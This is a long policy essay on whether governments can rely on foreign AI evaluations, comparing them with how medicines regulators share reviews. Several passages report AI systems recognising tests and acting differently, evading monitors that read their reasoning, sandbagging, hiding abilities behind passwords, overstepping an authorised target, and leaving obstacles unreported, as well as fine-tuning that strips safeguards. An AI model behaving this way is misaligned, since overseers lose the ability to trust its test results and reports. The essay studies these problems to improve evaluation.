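Developers' published results often come from a version that ordinary customers do not get. The earlier GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of writing attack code for known vulnerabilities, but OpenAI notes that its cybersecurity results reflect a special form of access called Daybreak Blue, "not the default production configuration". In another test, which OpenAI ran without production safeguards, models faced difficult or impossible tasks, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48 percent of the time. Testing models this way is useful because safeguards can hide an ability that a determined attacker might still reach. But a ministry that took these figures to describe the product on sale would probably overestimate how much hacking help an ordinary user can get and how often the model oversteps.

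The hardware that runs a model can also affect its performance. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* describes an investigation into complaints about Codex's performance, in which engineers tested each type of hardware, found slightly worse results on some older machines and took those machines out of service. Customers could not have found this difference by checking the model's name.

New versions also arrive quickly. OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September and released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September. Its system card for an update to those two models, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), came out on 7 October. The *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covered another variant, GPT-6.1 Terra, on 26 October, and the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed on 17 November. These five releases or updates came within 75 days, little more than a third of the time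 that the active part of a European drug review can take. An institute that spent two months testing GPT-6 Astra and writing up the results would have published its report just as the successor arrived.

### Open weights

Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download, which makes it easy to check that the model in use is the one that was tested. A standard program turns the weight files into a short string of characters called a hash, and changing even one number in the files produces a different hash. If an institute publishes the hash of the model it tested, the ministry can compare it with the hash of its own copy. The ministry can also run the model on its own computers, where the weights will stay the same until somebody replaces them. With a closed model, the ministry has to rely on the supplier's statement that the model is the one the institute tested.

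Vouching for a model's behaviour is much harder once somebody has modified it. A contractor might compress the weights to run on cheaper machines, or fine-tune them on old tax correspondence. The hash would then show that the model had changed but not whether the change mattered. Fine-tuning can damage safeguards cheaply. In 2023, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples for less than 20 cents, and it then answered many requests it had previously refused. Ordinary, harmless training data also weakened its safeguards, though less. They used OpenAI's own fine-tuning service, which the company could monitor and restrict, but nobody has such control over downloaded weights.

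A foreign report on an open model is therefore most useful to a ministry that runs the files unmodified. It is a poor guide to what criminals could do with the same files, because they can remove the safeguards that the institute tested. To assess that risk, the ministry would need results from testers who had tried to remove the safeguards.

### Models that recognise a test

Even if the tested frontier model is identical to the one in use, it may detect from odd details, such as a password left in plain view, that it is being tested, and then behave differently from how it would in real use. Medicines do not have this problem, because a tablet acts the same way whether or not the person taking it is in a trial. Volkswagen's diesel cars did something similar, with software that recognised an emissions test and cut pollution until the test was over. Volkswagen's engineers programmed that deliberately,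 but a model can come to recognise tests without anyone intending it.

Nolan (2025) reported in *‘I think you’re testing me’* that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often knew when it was being tested. A year later, according to Forkast, Apollo Research found signs of test awareness in 41.1 percent of GPT-6 Astra's samples at high reasoning effort. The real figure may be higher because, as Transformer points out, Astra puts less of its reasoning into words than earlier models did. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way. On 9 September, six days after publishing the system card, OpenAI added that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

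This problem was worse with the next model. In the GPT-6.2 system card, OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of test awareness than GPT-6 Astra, and that in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the card, Mowshowitz (2026) expects future Astra models to always recognise tests unless OpenAI changes course. This forecast is based on a short trend, but a relying authority would be unwise to count on the trend reversing.

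Suppose none of the tax ministry's 300 attack letters succeeds, but the model recognised 41 percent of them as tests and behaved more cautiously on those. Only about 177 letters would count as evidence, and the upper limit on the true success rate would rise from 1 percent to 1.7 percent. If the model recognised 90 percent, 30 letters would count and the limit would be about 10 percent. If it recognised all of them, the ministry would have learned nothing about real letters. The calculation assumes that the model is no more likely to recognise the letters that would otherwise have fooled it. This may be too optimistic, because those letters may look the most artificial.

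A model can recognise a test and still behave as it otherwise would, so how often it recognises tests is not a measure of how often this changes its behaviour. One way to measure the effect is to find the internal pattern that corresponds to the model thinking it is being tested, suppress it, and run the test again. Anthropic tried this on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and misbehaviour rose in some tests. An outside institute could do the same only if the developer gave it access to the model's internal workings.

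Test awareness weakens some findings more than others. A model that breaks into a network during a test has shown that it can, whether or not it knew it was being tested. A failure to break in is weaker evidence, because the model may have held back, which researchers call sandbagging. Mowshowitz raises this possibility for GPT-6.2's biology tests, where some scores fell slightly. Findings that a model rarely lies, cheats or oversteps are the least reliable, and they are the ones a ministry would most like to adopt from abroad. A foreign report can therefore justify refusing a model more easily than approving it.

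For the second kind of decision, the ministry's own tests may be better than the institute's. The 400 old letters came from real taxpayers, so the model would be unlikely to treat them differently from this week's post. The technicians could also hide their 300 attack letters among genuine ones. An institute that tests for many countries cannot easily do this, because it receives no letters from taxpayers.

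### What could replace sameness

Medicines and device regulation suggest several possible replacements for sameness, though no published scheme appears to apply them to foreign AI evaluations.

A version identifier is the simplest way to link the tested product to the one in use. *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol* (Willison, 2026) notes that OpenAI's programming interface offers the new models as gpt-6.2-astra and gpt-6.2-sol. A contract could name one of these, and a report could state which one the institute tested. But the Codex example shows that a model identifier is not enough, because the same model behaves differently with different instructions. A useful identifier would also cover the system prompt, tools, safeguards and settings, and would change whenever any of them did. The supplier could sign a record of these without publishing its contents. A ministry that did not trust the record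 could mark the same 400 letters again every few months. A fall in the share of correct drafts from 90 to 85 percent would be unlikely to be chance, but a fall to 88 percent could easily be, so this check would catch only fairly large changes.

The ministry could also sort changes into classes, as regulators do for medicines, and require a retest above some threshold. New weights would count as a major variation, a revised filter as a minor one, and a new on-screen button as a notification. But the size of a change to an AI system is a poor guide to its effect, and there is much less experience of which sentences can safely be removed from a system prompt than the decades regulators have had with changes such as a new solvent in a factory.

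Setting the threshold by test results would be safer. After every change, the supplier or ministry would rerun a fixed set of tests, and a large enough shift in the results would trigger a full evaluation. The threshold should apply to each test separately, because an average can hide a decline on a few tests. GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's alignment tests but worse on two that measured whether it mentioned obstacles. An average could have stayed within bounds and hidden that failure, which is the one that matters to a tax officer. Separate thresholds would still miss a new kind of failure that no test covers.

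Expiry dates need no cooperation from the supplier. A ministry could decide to stop relying on any report six months after the tests. The date is crude, since a model might change the day after testing or not at all. But it allows for improvements in attackers' methods, which identifiers and thresholds miss. If nobody could break the safeguards in March, somebody may have found a way by September, even if the product is identical. A finding that the model can write working attack code does not go out of date in the same way. It would make sense to put expiry dates on reassuring findings and keep the alarming ones until someone shows that the developer has fixed the problem.

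Agreeing on a range of permitted changes in advance, as in the FDA's plans, would require the most from the supplier. The FDA can approve a range for a lung-scan program because the program has a defined use and therefore a measure of success. A general-purpose model has no single measure of success, so an institute could hardly approve a range for everything the model might do. A tax authority has a narrower task, so it could let the supplier adjust the safeguards and system prompt as long as at least 90 percent of the drafts were correct, none of the 300 attacks succeeded and the model reported every missing file in a separate set of trials. The ministry would have to keep some of its test letters secret so that the supplier couldn't tune the system to pass them, and it would need the right to return to the previous version if an update failed.

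Such an agreement depends on bargaining power. The law requires a drug company to report changes, whereas an AI supplier would do so because a customer had written it into a contract, and a country of eight million people is not a large customer. The ministry might have to join with others or choose a supplier that lets customers stay on a fixed version. However, a fixed version may not get the latest security repairs, and the supplier will eventually withdraw it. The ministry will then need a new foreign report on the replacement, or enough tests of its own to manage without one.

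## Common standards for tests and results

A foreign report on the right product can still be of little use if its readers cannot tell how the reviewers got their figures or what counts as a good result. Medicines regulators seldom have this problem with one another's reports because they have spent decades agreeing on how companies should run studies and write them up.

### How medicines regulators came to use one format

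Much of that agreement comes from ICH, the council in which regulators and drug companies write common technical guidelines. It began as the International Conference on Harmonisation, at a meeting in Brussels in April 1990. The six parties were the regulators of the European Community, Japan and the United States, and a drug industry association from each. The WHO, Canada and the European Free Trade Association (EFTA) sent observers. Neither patients nor the regulators of poorer countries took part. Brazil and South Korea joined as members in 2016 and China in 2017, years after the main guidelines came into use. Companies helped write the rules for their own products, which is an obvious weakness, but they also knew best which studies they were repeating only because one regulator required a different method.

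ICH guidelines cover most of what the company in the earlier example did to test its blood-pressure tablet. For drugs meant for long-term use against conditions that are not immediately life-threatening, a 1994 guideline suggests that about 1,500 people should have taken the drug before approval, 300 to 600 of them for six months and at least 100 for a year. Good clinical practice, which ICH agreed in 1996, sets rules for consent, ethical review and record-keeping, so that an inspector can trace a figure in the final report back to a patient's hospital file. Regulators also largely share endpoints, the outcomes researchers measure to judge whether a drug works. For a blood-pressure drug, the usual endpoint is the fall in blood pressure, and the company does not normally have to show that fewer patients have strokes.

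The Common Technical Document fixes where each kind of evidence goes in the dossier. Module 1 holds the forms and leaflets specific to each territory, Module 2 the summaries, Module 3 the quality data, Module 4 the animal studies and Module 5 the trials in people. If an EMA report mentions that a tablet weakened in humid storage, an assessor in Accra can find the stability figures in section 3.2.P.8 of the company's Ghanaian application. ICH finished the document in November 2000, more than ten years after the Brussels meeting, and the EU and Japan made it compulsory in July 2003.

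### What a method does and what a pass mark does

Regulators can agree on how to run a study without agreeing on what result counts as a pass. Bioequivalence studies, which companies use to get generic medicines approved, show the difference.

Suppose a generic manufacturer copies the blood-pressure tablet. It recruits 36 healthy volunteers and gives half of them the original and half the copy. After a break long enough for the drug to leave the body, the groups swap. Staff take blood samples over a day or two to measure each person's total exposure to the drug and its peak concentration. Statisticians calculate the average ratio of copy to original for both measures, with a 90 percent confidence interval around each. The copy normally passes if both intervals lie entirely between 80 and 125 percent. The upper limit is 125 because that is 100 divided by 0.8, so a copy that delivers four-fifths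 as much drug as the original is treated the same way as an original that delivers four-fifths as much as the copy.

The copy passes on total exposure if the ratio is 95 percent, with an interval from 88 to 103. It fails if the ratio is 92 percent but the interval runs from 79 to 107. The average is nearly as good in the second case, but the study has not ruled out a difference that is too large.

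The same result can also pass under one rule and fail under another. For drugs where a small difference in dose can harm the patient, such as the transplant drug ciclosporin, the EU narrows the limits to about 90 to 111 percent, so an interval from 88 to 103 percent would fail. Nobody would have to repeat the study to apply the narrower limits, because the method is the same.

A shared pass mark is much less useful without a shared test method. If two laboratories both applied the 80 to 125 percent limits, but one gave the tablets after a fatty breakfast and the other on an empty stomach, their results might not be comparable. ICH adopted its first common guideline on bioequivalence studies for ordinary tablets in July 2024, more than thirty years after the FDA settled on the limits. Until then, assessors had to read each study's methods.

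A relying authority can apply its own pass mark to someone else's measurements, provided it understands how they were made. Under recognition, it must also accept the other party's pass mark.

### Guidance for AI tests

The closest thing to an ICH guideline for AI testing is *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network completed this document, its first on best practice, in July 2026, twenty months after its founding, and wrote it for outside evaluators. It builds on AI 800-2, a set of voluntary practices from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST asked for comments on a draft of AI 800-2 by 31 March 2026 and conceded that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". The network's document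 still linked to that draft in July.

Both texts deal with automated evaluations, in which software, often another language model, marks the answers. Under the network's advice, an institute that wants to know whether a model could help somebody carry out a cyberattack should first write down why it is asking, since a test for ranking models may be unsuitable for judging the risk of misuse. It should then define the construct, the exact ability it means to measure. A multiple-choice exam on network security would measure what the model can recall, and a model might do very well on it without being able to break into anything. Evaluators call this a problem of construct validity. The network wants them to explain how their tasks relate to the real ability, to read the questions themselves where they can, and to consider whether the model has already seen the questions in training.

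The protocol is the full set of procedures for choosing questions, putting them to the model and marking the answers. The network says the marking should always be the same for every model, but the prompts and settings can differ. A prompt that works well for one model may work badly for another, so an evaluator who wants to know what each model can do at its best should adapt the prompts and settings to that model.

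Adapting them can unintentionally inflate scores. If evaluators adjust their prompts until the model does well on 100 questions and then report the score on the same questions, the score partly reflects the adjusting. The network therefore suggests setting aside a handful of questions for exploration, using 70 to 80 percent for tuning, and keeping the remaining 20 to 30 percent unseen for the final score. It calls failing to separate the questions one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

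This remedy is harder to use when good questions are scarce, because it leaves fewer for the final test. If 25 questions remain and a model answers 20 correctly, it scores 80 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 61 to 91 percent. A ministry that required at least 70 percent could not tell whether the model had met its requirement. The network says that the number of questions matters more than the percentages, and it asks evaluators to report uncertainty with every result. NIST has proposed a statistical model for estimating that uncertainty and demonstrated it on 22 frontier models and three benchmarks.

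Evaluators should keep complete logs of what the model received and produced, and of how any AI judge scored the output. They should also record the model version, the company serving it, the settings, and whether the safeguards were on. These records are comparable to the patient files behind a clinical trial. An outsider with the logs could tell whether a model failed a task because it lacked the ability, misread the instructions or refused to answer.

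The list of what the document leaves out is at least as important for a relying state. It does not cover:

- agentic tests, in which the model uses tools over many steps;
- red-team tests of safeguards;
- propensity tests, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way;
- human-uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps people do something compared with, say, an internet search;
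- assessments that need specialists to judge professional work;
- the interpretation of results.

Most of the evidence governments want about dangerous models falls under one of these headings. The tax authority in the earlier example also needs red-team and propensity tests. The network points to other guidance on some of the omitted tests, and AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says agentic capabilities will get particular attention in the next round of work. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) presents its researchers' findings on how reliable AI agents are.

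Leaving out interpretation means there is no pass mark, as if ICH had explained how to take the blood samples and calculate the ratio but had not set the acceptance range of 80% to 125%.

### The European code

The EU has gone further in making good methods an obligation. Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but developers that sign it can use it to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Appendix 3 of the code's safety and security chapter requires evaluations to have internal validity (the result reflects the model's ability, not a flaw in the test), external validity (the result holds outside the laboratory) and reproducibility (other people can get the same result). The code also requires strong elicitation, which means that evaluators should try about as hard as a realistic attacker would to draw out the model's abilities, and should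 take precautions against a model that hides them.

These requirements are demanding and cover kinds of test that the network's document omits. But the code largely lets developers set the pass mark. Each signatory defines its own risk tiers and explains why it considers a given level of risk acceptable. Two companies could get the same score on the same hacking test and reach opposite conclusions about release, and both might be following the code. The EU AI Office can challenge a company's reasoning, but a foreign ministry that reads the result has no agreed limit to check it against.

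### Two scores for one model

Even a well-documented test can produce more than one correct result. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games made by ARC Prize, a nonprofit. The player sees a coloured grid and must work out the rules and the goal without instructions. The score is based on how many actions the model needs compared with how many people new to the game need. A score of 100 percent means the model finished every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline.

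*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3 percent on the standard setup. The gap was larger for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which scored 97.5 percent on an adapted setup and 49.8 percent on the standard one. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the standard table with 81.2 percent. Comparing Astra's 100 percent with Fable's 81.2 percent would suggest that Astra was well ahead, but it was about 11 points behind on the standard setup. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026), a Brazilian news report, included ARC Prize's confirmation of the 100 percent score but did not mention the standard setup.

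The two setups, described in ARC Prize's report on the previous model, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, differ mainly in what the model can remember. On the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The adapted one keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and summarises long conversations. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on the standard setup and 99.9 percent on the adapted one. Its standard score also depended heavily on reasoning effort, rising from 17.5 percent at low effort to 62.7 percent at the maximum, while its adapted score never fell below 96.7 percent. A report that named the model and the setup but not the effort could therefore still mislead.

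In July, OpenAI had complained about the standard setup. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3 percent on the public games with the official software and 38.3 percent with the two memory settings that OpenAI uses in its own products. OpenAI recommended that people comparing models rely on tests with those settings. It has a commercial interest in the higher score, but it is right that customers who use its products get the memory too. ARC Prize replied that a standard setup without company-specific settings keeps the comparison fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

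Outsiders then did much better than either. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had the model write each game's rules as a small program, test the program against what happened, and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 95.35 percent with the same weights. Some of the gain came from second attempts, because they reran any game that scored below 80, using a higher effort, and kept the better result.

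Which number a relying state should use depends on the decision it has to make. According to AISI's summary, the French AI institute recommends first settling what decision an evaluation will inform, for whom, and which results would change the next step.

A security agency that wants to know how dangerous a model could be should use the highest credible score from a relevant test, because attackers don't have to use the standard software. Even OpenAI's improved score of 38.3 percent was far below what Zeng and colleagues got from the same model. The agency should also treat the highest score as a minimum estimate of the model's abilities, since someone may later build better tools.

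A ministry choosing a supplier needs scores from the setup closest to the one it will run. If it plans to use each company's own memory features, it should compare the companies' adapted scores. If it wants software that can switch between suppliers, perhaps because it fears losing access to American models, the standard scores may be a better guide. The test consists of puzzle games, so neither 70.3 nor 100 is much evidence of how well a model would handle tax letters. TecStudio reported complaints that GPT-6.2 Astra interrupted long tasks with odd questions and repeated steps in a loop, which would annoy a tax officer even if the model scored well on the games.

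ARC Prize has decided to publish both kinds of score with clear labels. An AI institute that expects foreign readers would be wise to do the same, because adding a column to its results would cost much less than a second foreign evaluation.

### Whether common standards must come first

The history of medicines suggests that states need not agree on standards before they rely on one another. The WHO launched its certification scheme for medicines in 1969, so importing countries were using foreign regulators' statements about drugs more than twenty years before ICH met. In 1979, members of EFTA set up a scheme for sharing evaluation reports on medicines, 21 years before the Common Technical Document existed. The reports were harder to use than today's, and regulators had to allow for differences in how companies had tested their drugs, but regulators still found the reports worth having.

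Regulators that share standards can still reach different decisions. The FDA and the EMA both work to ICH guidelines, and both had seen the same two main trials of aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease. The FDA approved it in June 2021, largely because it cleared deposits of a protein called amyloid from the brain. Six months later the EMA's committee recommended refusal because it did not think the link between clearing amyloid and helping patients had been established.

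Medicines regulation, like AI evaluation, lacks agreed pass marks for many decisions. For example, no ICH guideline requires a blood-pressure tablet to lower pressure by a fixed amount. Numerical limits, such as those for bioequivalence, work for narrow questions, but assessors have to judge whether a medicine's benefits outweigh its risks. The regulator then gives a decision and its reasons, which a relying authority can use as a starting point. Most AI evaluations, by contrast, end with measurements, so the relying state has to decide for itself whether the results are acceptable.

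A stronger objection is that people disagree more about what to measure in AI than in medicine. Nearly everyone wants fewer strokes, and doctors know from long experience that blood pressure is connected with strokes. Ettehad and colleagues pooled 123 trials in 2016 and found that lowering systolic pressure by 10 mmHg cut strokes by about 27 percent. Nobody can yet say how many more successful cyberattacks to expect when a model's score on a hacking test rises by 10 points. For some properties, governments want different things. Chinese rules require generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values", so a model could pass a Chinese test of political content by giving answers that would fail a German one.

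Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, explain that evaluators often have no stable correct answer to test against, so they argue that a system is no worse than whatever people used before. A bioequivalence study is also a comparison, but the original drug has been through a full review, while the human or automated system used as the baseline for AI often has not. Lee and colleagues add that organisations use the same words for different claims, so "robust" may mean something quite different from one team to another. Tiedrich (2026), in *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, points out that policymakers agree present evaluations are inadequate. Agreeing on what would be adequate is harder, and the Paris Declaration promises common standards without settling that question.

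Agreeing too firmly on a particular test also carries some risk. A generic manufacturer that adjusts its tablet until it passes a bioequivalence study has made a closer copy, but an AI developer that trains its model for a well-known set of questions may raise the score without making the model more useful or safer. Keeping the questions secret helps, though perhaps not always. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) simulated a market of AI developers, customers, regulators and investors. When the simulated evaluator kept its benchmarks private, the gap between scores and customers' satisfaction shrank on most benchmarks but grew on a few. They present this as a hypothesis to investigate, since the outcome depends on how they built the market. Still, the result suggests that institutes should standardise procedures and reporting before questions.

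Common standards that cover only part of an assessment can still support reliance for that part. South Africa sets a precedent by having separate routes for the clinical and quality parts of a drug application. Nobody seems to have proposed a similar split for AI in detail, but it would let a state accept a foreign institute's automated capability tests if the institute had followed the network's guidance and published its settings. The state would review agentic and red-team results case by case, paying attention to the method, and treat claims about the model's usual behaviour as a reason to run its own tests.

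At present this would cover only a modest share of what a ministry needs to know, because the common guidance deals with the tests that are easiest to standardise. The missing pass mark is less of an obstacle, since the ministry can set one for its own purpose. It should do so before it opens the foreign report, because officials who already know that a model they want to buy scored 84 percent will find it easy to decide that 80 is enough.

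## Judging whether a reviewer is competent

A ministry can set its own pass mark, but it cannot easily tell whether a foreign institute ran its tests well. Small medicines regulators have the same difficulty with foreign reviewers, because few can send staff abroad to watch an assessment. For many years, these regulators and the organisations that buy medicines for poorer countries used a ready-made list of regulators to trust.

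### The old label

The WHO called the regulators on this list stringent regulatory authorities, or SRAs. If an SRA had approved a medicine, a buyer such as the Global Fund could generally accept its quality without another full review. The Global Fund pays for much of the treatment of AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria in poorer countries. WHO (2021) dates the practice to 2003 and the first published definition to 2008, in its policy on the scheme that replaced the label.

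A regulator counted as stringent if it had certain ties to the ICH. When the ICH reorganised in October 2015 and opened itself to more countries, every new member would have become stringent by joining. In 2017 the WHO therefore restricted the label to regulators that had those ties before 23 October 2015. Under the wording that WHO's prequalification team adopted, these were the ICH's members at the time (the United States, the EU and Japan) and its observers, which included Canada and Switzerland. Australia, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway also qualified, because they had binding mutual recognition agreements with an ICH member.

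Nobody had examined these regulators before putting them on the list, and the ICH had no mandate to assess anyone's competence. The label also covered everything a regulator did, so an agency that was good at reviewing new drugs counted as equally good at inspecting factories. *WHO-listed authorities (WLA) framework* (2024), a study by WHO staff, adds that the list was closed to newcomers and heavily weighted towards rich industrialised countries. Regulators at an international conference had already asked WHO to consider dropping the word "stringent" (WHO, *17th ICDRA recommendations*, 2016).

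The label was easy to use and probably right about most of the regulators it covered, but it was worse at identifying competent regulators elsewhere. South Korea joined the ICH a year too late to qualify, and Singapore was not on the list, yet their regulators were two of the first three to pass the WHO's new evaluation for medicines.

### Maturity levels

The WHO now starts with its Global Benchmarking Tool, which Khadem Broojerdi, Sillo and colleagues (2020), in *The World Health Organization Global Benchmarking Tool*, describe. The tool covers the regulatory system as a whole and eight functions, including marketing authorisation, factory inspection, laboratory testing and the monitoring of side effects. It breaks these down into 268 detailed requirements, and assessors rate each one on a four-step scale from "not implemented" to "fully implemented". The ratings produce a maturity level:

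1. Some elements of a regulatory system exist.
2. The system is developing and performs essential functions only in part.
3. The system is stable, well-functioning and integrated. This is the WHO's target for every country, and Mozambique reached it in August 2026.
4. The system performs at an advanced level and keeps improving.

The weakest function sets the overall level. A regulator with seven functions at level 3 and one at level 2 is at level 2.

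A high level shows that a regulator has suitable laws, procedures and staff, but it is weaker evidence that the regulator's assessors would notice a flaw in a drug trial. In the 2024 study, a WHO official said that the tool was for building capacity and was not designed to assess performance. The WHO therefore added a second stage, the performance evaluation, for regulators that want others to rely on them. A regulator that passes becomes a WHO Listed Authority (WLA).

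### How Singapore got onto the list

Singapore's regulator, the Health Sciences Authority (HSA), went through both stages. *From benchmarking to global leadership*, an account by HSA staff (Toh, Lim and colleagues, 2026), reports that about 50 people spent some 11,000 hours preparing, roughly a year's work for six full-time employees. The HSA sent the WHO close to 1,000 documents. In October and November 2021, 17 assessors from foreign regulators spent ten days checking the evidence and interviewing staff by video. The assessors left out one function, the release of vaccine batches, which left 251 requirements to check. In February 2022, Singapore became the first country the WHO placed at level 4 for medicines.

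The performance evaluation began that October. To enter it, a regulator needs at least level 3 overall and must meet the level 4 requirements for each function it wants listed. In Singapore, WHO assessors followed HSA inspectors as they inspected clinical trials, and visited two hospitals to see how side-effect reporting worked in practice. Experts also read the HSA's reviews of two marketing applications and two clinical trial applications. For factory inspections and laboratory testing, the WHO accepted the HSA's standing in two international networks and did no further checks.

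In October 2023 the WHO listed Singapore for six functions but not for market surveillance, because its regulator, the HSA, did not regularly sample medicines from places such as retail pharmacies. The HSA had considered this unnecessary, since it already sampled at wholesalers and inspected the supply chain. It then started sampling at pharmacies, and none of those samples failed. The WHO added market surveillance to the listing in May 2024.

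The evaluation is much better evidence of competence than a membership list, but it has gaps. The experts read only two marketing reviews, and they chose the applications from lists that the HSA supplied. Even if they had chosen at random, and one review in ten had a serious flaw, there would be an 81 percent chance that both were sound. Toh and colleagues disclose that the HSA had also helped write the criteria used to judge its inspections and licensing, which few regulators get to do.

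Former SRAs had an easier route. *WHO Listed Authorities (WLA) and promoting reliance* (Khadem Broojerdi, 2022) describes the WHO's plan for these agencies to assess themselves against selected requirements, mainly on good regulatory practice and quality management. WHO staff would then review the results on paper. This saved a lot of work on agencies with long records, but it also means that their success in the new scheme is only modest evidence that they deserved the SRA label.

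A listing states which products and functions it covers, and a regulator cannot be listed for a function it leaves entirely to others. An advisory group checks the WHO's recommendation before the WHO publishes the listing. Relying authorities can still ignore a listing. This separation by product and function makes the list harder to use, and a buyer at a UN agency complained in the 2024 study about having to keep track of who was listed for what. But a single label for everything would bring back one of the SRA's faults.

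### Where the list stands

In December 2025, WHO (2025) announced the listing of Australia and Indonesia, which brought the total to 41 authorities from 39 countries. Australia's regulator was the last former stringent regulatory authority to be listed. Indonesia's was the first stand-alone agency from a middle-income country. Bulgaria, then still a middle-income country, had joined in May 2024, but as part of the European network. No other medicines regulator seems to have been listed since December 2025, and the list published by WHO (2025) still carried that month's date in August 2026.

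The list is only slightly less dominated by rich countries than the old one. Thirty-two of the 39 countries are European, and none is in Africa or Latin America. The evaluation is voluntary and expensive, and a regulator with a few dozen assessors would struggle to find the 11,000 hours it takes. But in the 2024 study, another WHO official said that politicians and manufacturers were pressing the organisation to list their national regulators quickly because they wanted to sell abroad.

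For medical devices, the WHO has temporarily returned to something like the old method. In July 2026, it published a transitional list of 12 authorities, including those of Brazil, China, Russia and the United States (WHO, 2026). *WHO announces first global list of medical device regulators* (Eglovitch, 2026) describes them as bodies that have demonstrated effective oversight. But according to its notes, the WHO built the list from an earlier list of recognised authorities and the membership of an international forum's management committee. The authorities still have to pass an evaluation to become full WLAs. Their transitional status will last for five years after the WHO publishes its guidance on that evaluation, so other countries may rely on membership for years.

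### When a reference authority gets worse

A listing describes a regulator as it was when evaluated, and good regulators can decline. Recent events at the FDA have given authorities that rely on it reason to watch it closely. In March 2025 the US health department announced that it would cut about 3,500 FDA jobs, though it said this would not affect drug reviewers or inspectors. Peter Marks, who ran the centre responsible for vaccines, resigned the same month after disagreements with the health secretary. The head of the drug centre resigned in November, and the successor announced plans to retire about three weeks after being appointed.

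None of this proves that the FDA's reviews have become worse. Better evidence would be a rise in the number of drugs the FDA approved but other regulators refused on the same data, or assessment reports that no longer covered questions answered in earlier ones.

The WHO's policy allows for the possibility that a listed regulator will get worse. A first listing lasts five years. After renewal it has no expiry date, but the WHO continues to monitor the regulator. If a change raises enough concern, the WHO re-evaluates the functions in question. It can remove a regulator from the list after discussing the matter with it and with the advisory group, and must then publish its reasons. This process is fair to the regulator but may be slow for everyone else. The European regulators listed in May 2024 are not due for renewal until June 2029, according to the list from WHO (2025), so an authority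 that relied on the routine check could wait years for it.

The United States left the WHO in January 2026. Under the policy, a listing starts with a request from a member state, but the operating principles do not cover a regulator whose country later leaves. The WHO still treats the FDA as a reference, since it added the FDA to the device list five months after the withdrawal. That seems sensible, because leaving the WHO does not change how FDA staff assess a dossier. But it could make the FDA harder to monitor, because the WHO has no power to demand documents or watch inspections, and a government that has left may be less willing to provide access to either.

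A relying authority can protect itself without waiting for the WHO. It could ask for a second regulator's report on new drugs. It could keep using old FDA reports, because later staff departures don't affect the quality of a review completed in 2022, but it would need another source for later safety warnings. A country that relied mainly on the FDA would have to change much more than South Africa, which would have to change little because its abridged reviews have seldom used the FDA's clinical reports.

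AI evaluation has fewer substitute reviewers than medicines regulation. The American centre has already stopped publishing its reports on individual models, and few other public bodies have the access and staff to produce similar ones.

### What a test of AI institutes could measure

No public body seems to benchmark AI institutes. The members of the evaluation network are the obvious shortlist for a government looking for an institute to rely on, but membership has much the same weakness as the SRA label. It shows that a government takes part in discussions about methods, but it is very little evidence of how good that government's testers are.

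*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) suggests some criteria. It compares nine auditing regimes, including those for aircraft, nuclear cybersecurity and medical software, on their auditors' independence, competence, capacity and access to information. It concludes that public bodies should be directly involved in the most safety-critical AI tests, and that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of staff for this. The paper describes its staffing estimates as rough, and it does not measure whether any of the nine regimes worked well.

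These criteria mostly describe what an auditor has. A relying state would also want evidence of how well the auditor performs, as it would for a drug regulator. The WHO's methods and ordinary laboratory practice suggest five things to measure, although applying them to AI institutes is an extrapolation.

The simplest check is whether an institute gets the right answer on a model that others have already tested. Medical laboratories routinely do this by analysing identical blood samples and comparing their results. For AI, an organiser could give every institute the same open-weight model and ask how often it succeeds at a kind of hacking task. The organiser would need plenty of tasks, because small samples can produce large differences by chance. If two institutes each used 100 different tasks of equal difficulty and reported success rates of 42 and 31 percent, the gap could easily be chance.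 The same gap with 400 tasks each would almost certainly not be.

Agreement between institutes is not enough to show that they are competent, because they may all have missed the same ability. The organiser could test elicitation by hiding an ability in a model and seeing which institutes find it. In 2024, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues trained "password-locked" models, which performed well on a task only when the prompt contained a password. Further training on a few good examples was often enough to restore the ability without the password. An institute that reported such a model as harmless would have failed much like a drug assessor who overlooked a toxic impurity. A model that has learned to hide an ability by itself may be harder to unlock, so passing this test would be less conclusive than failing it.

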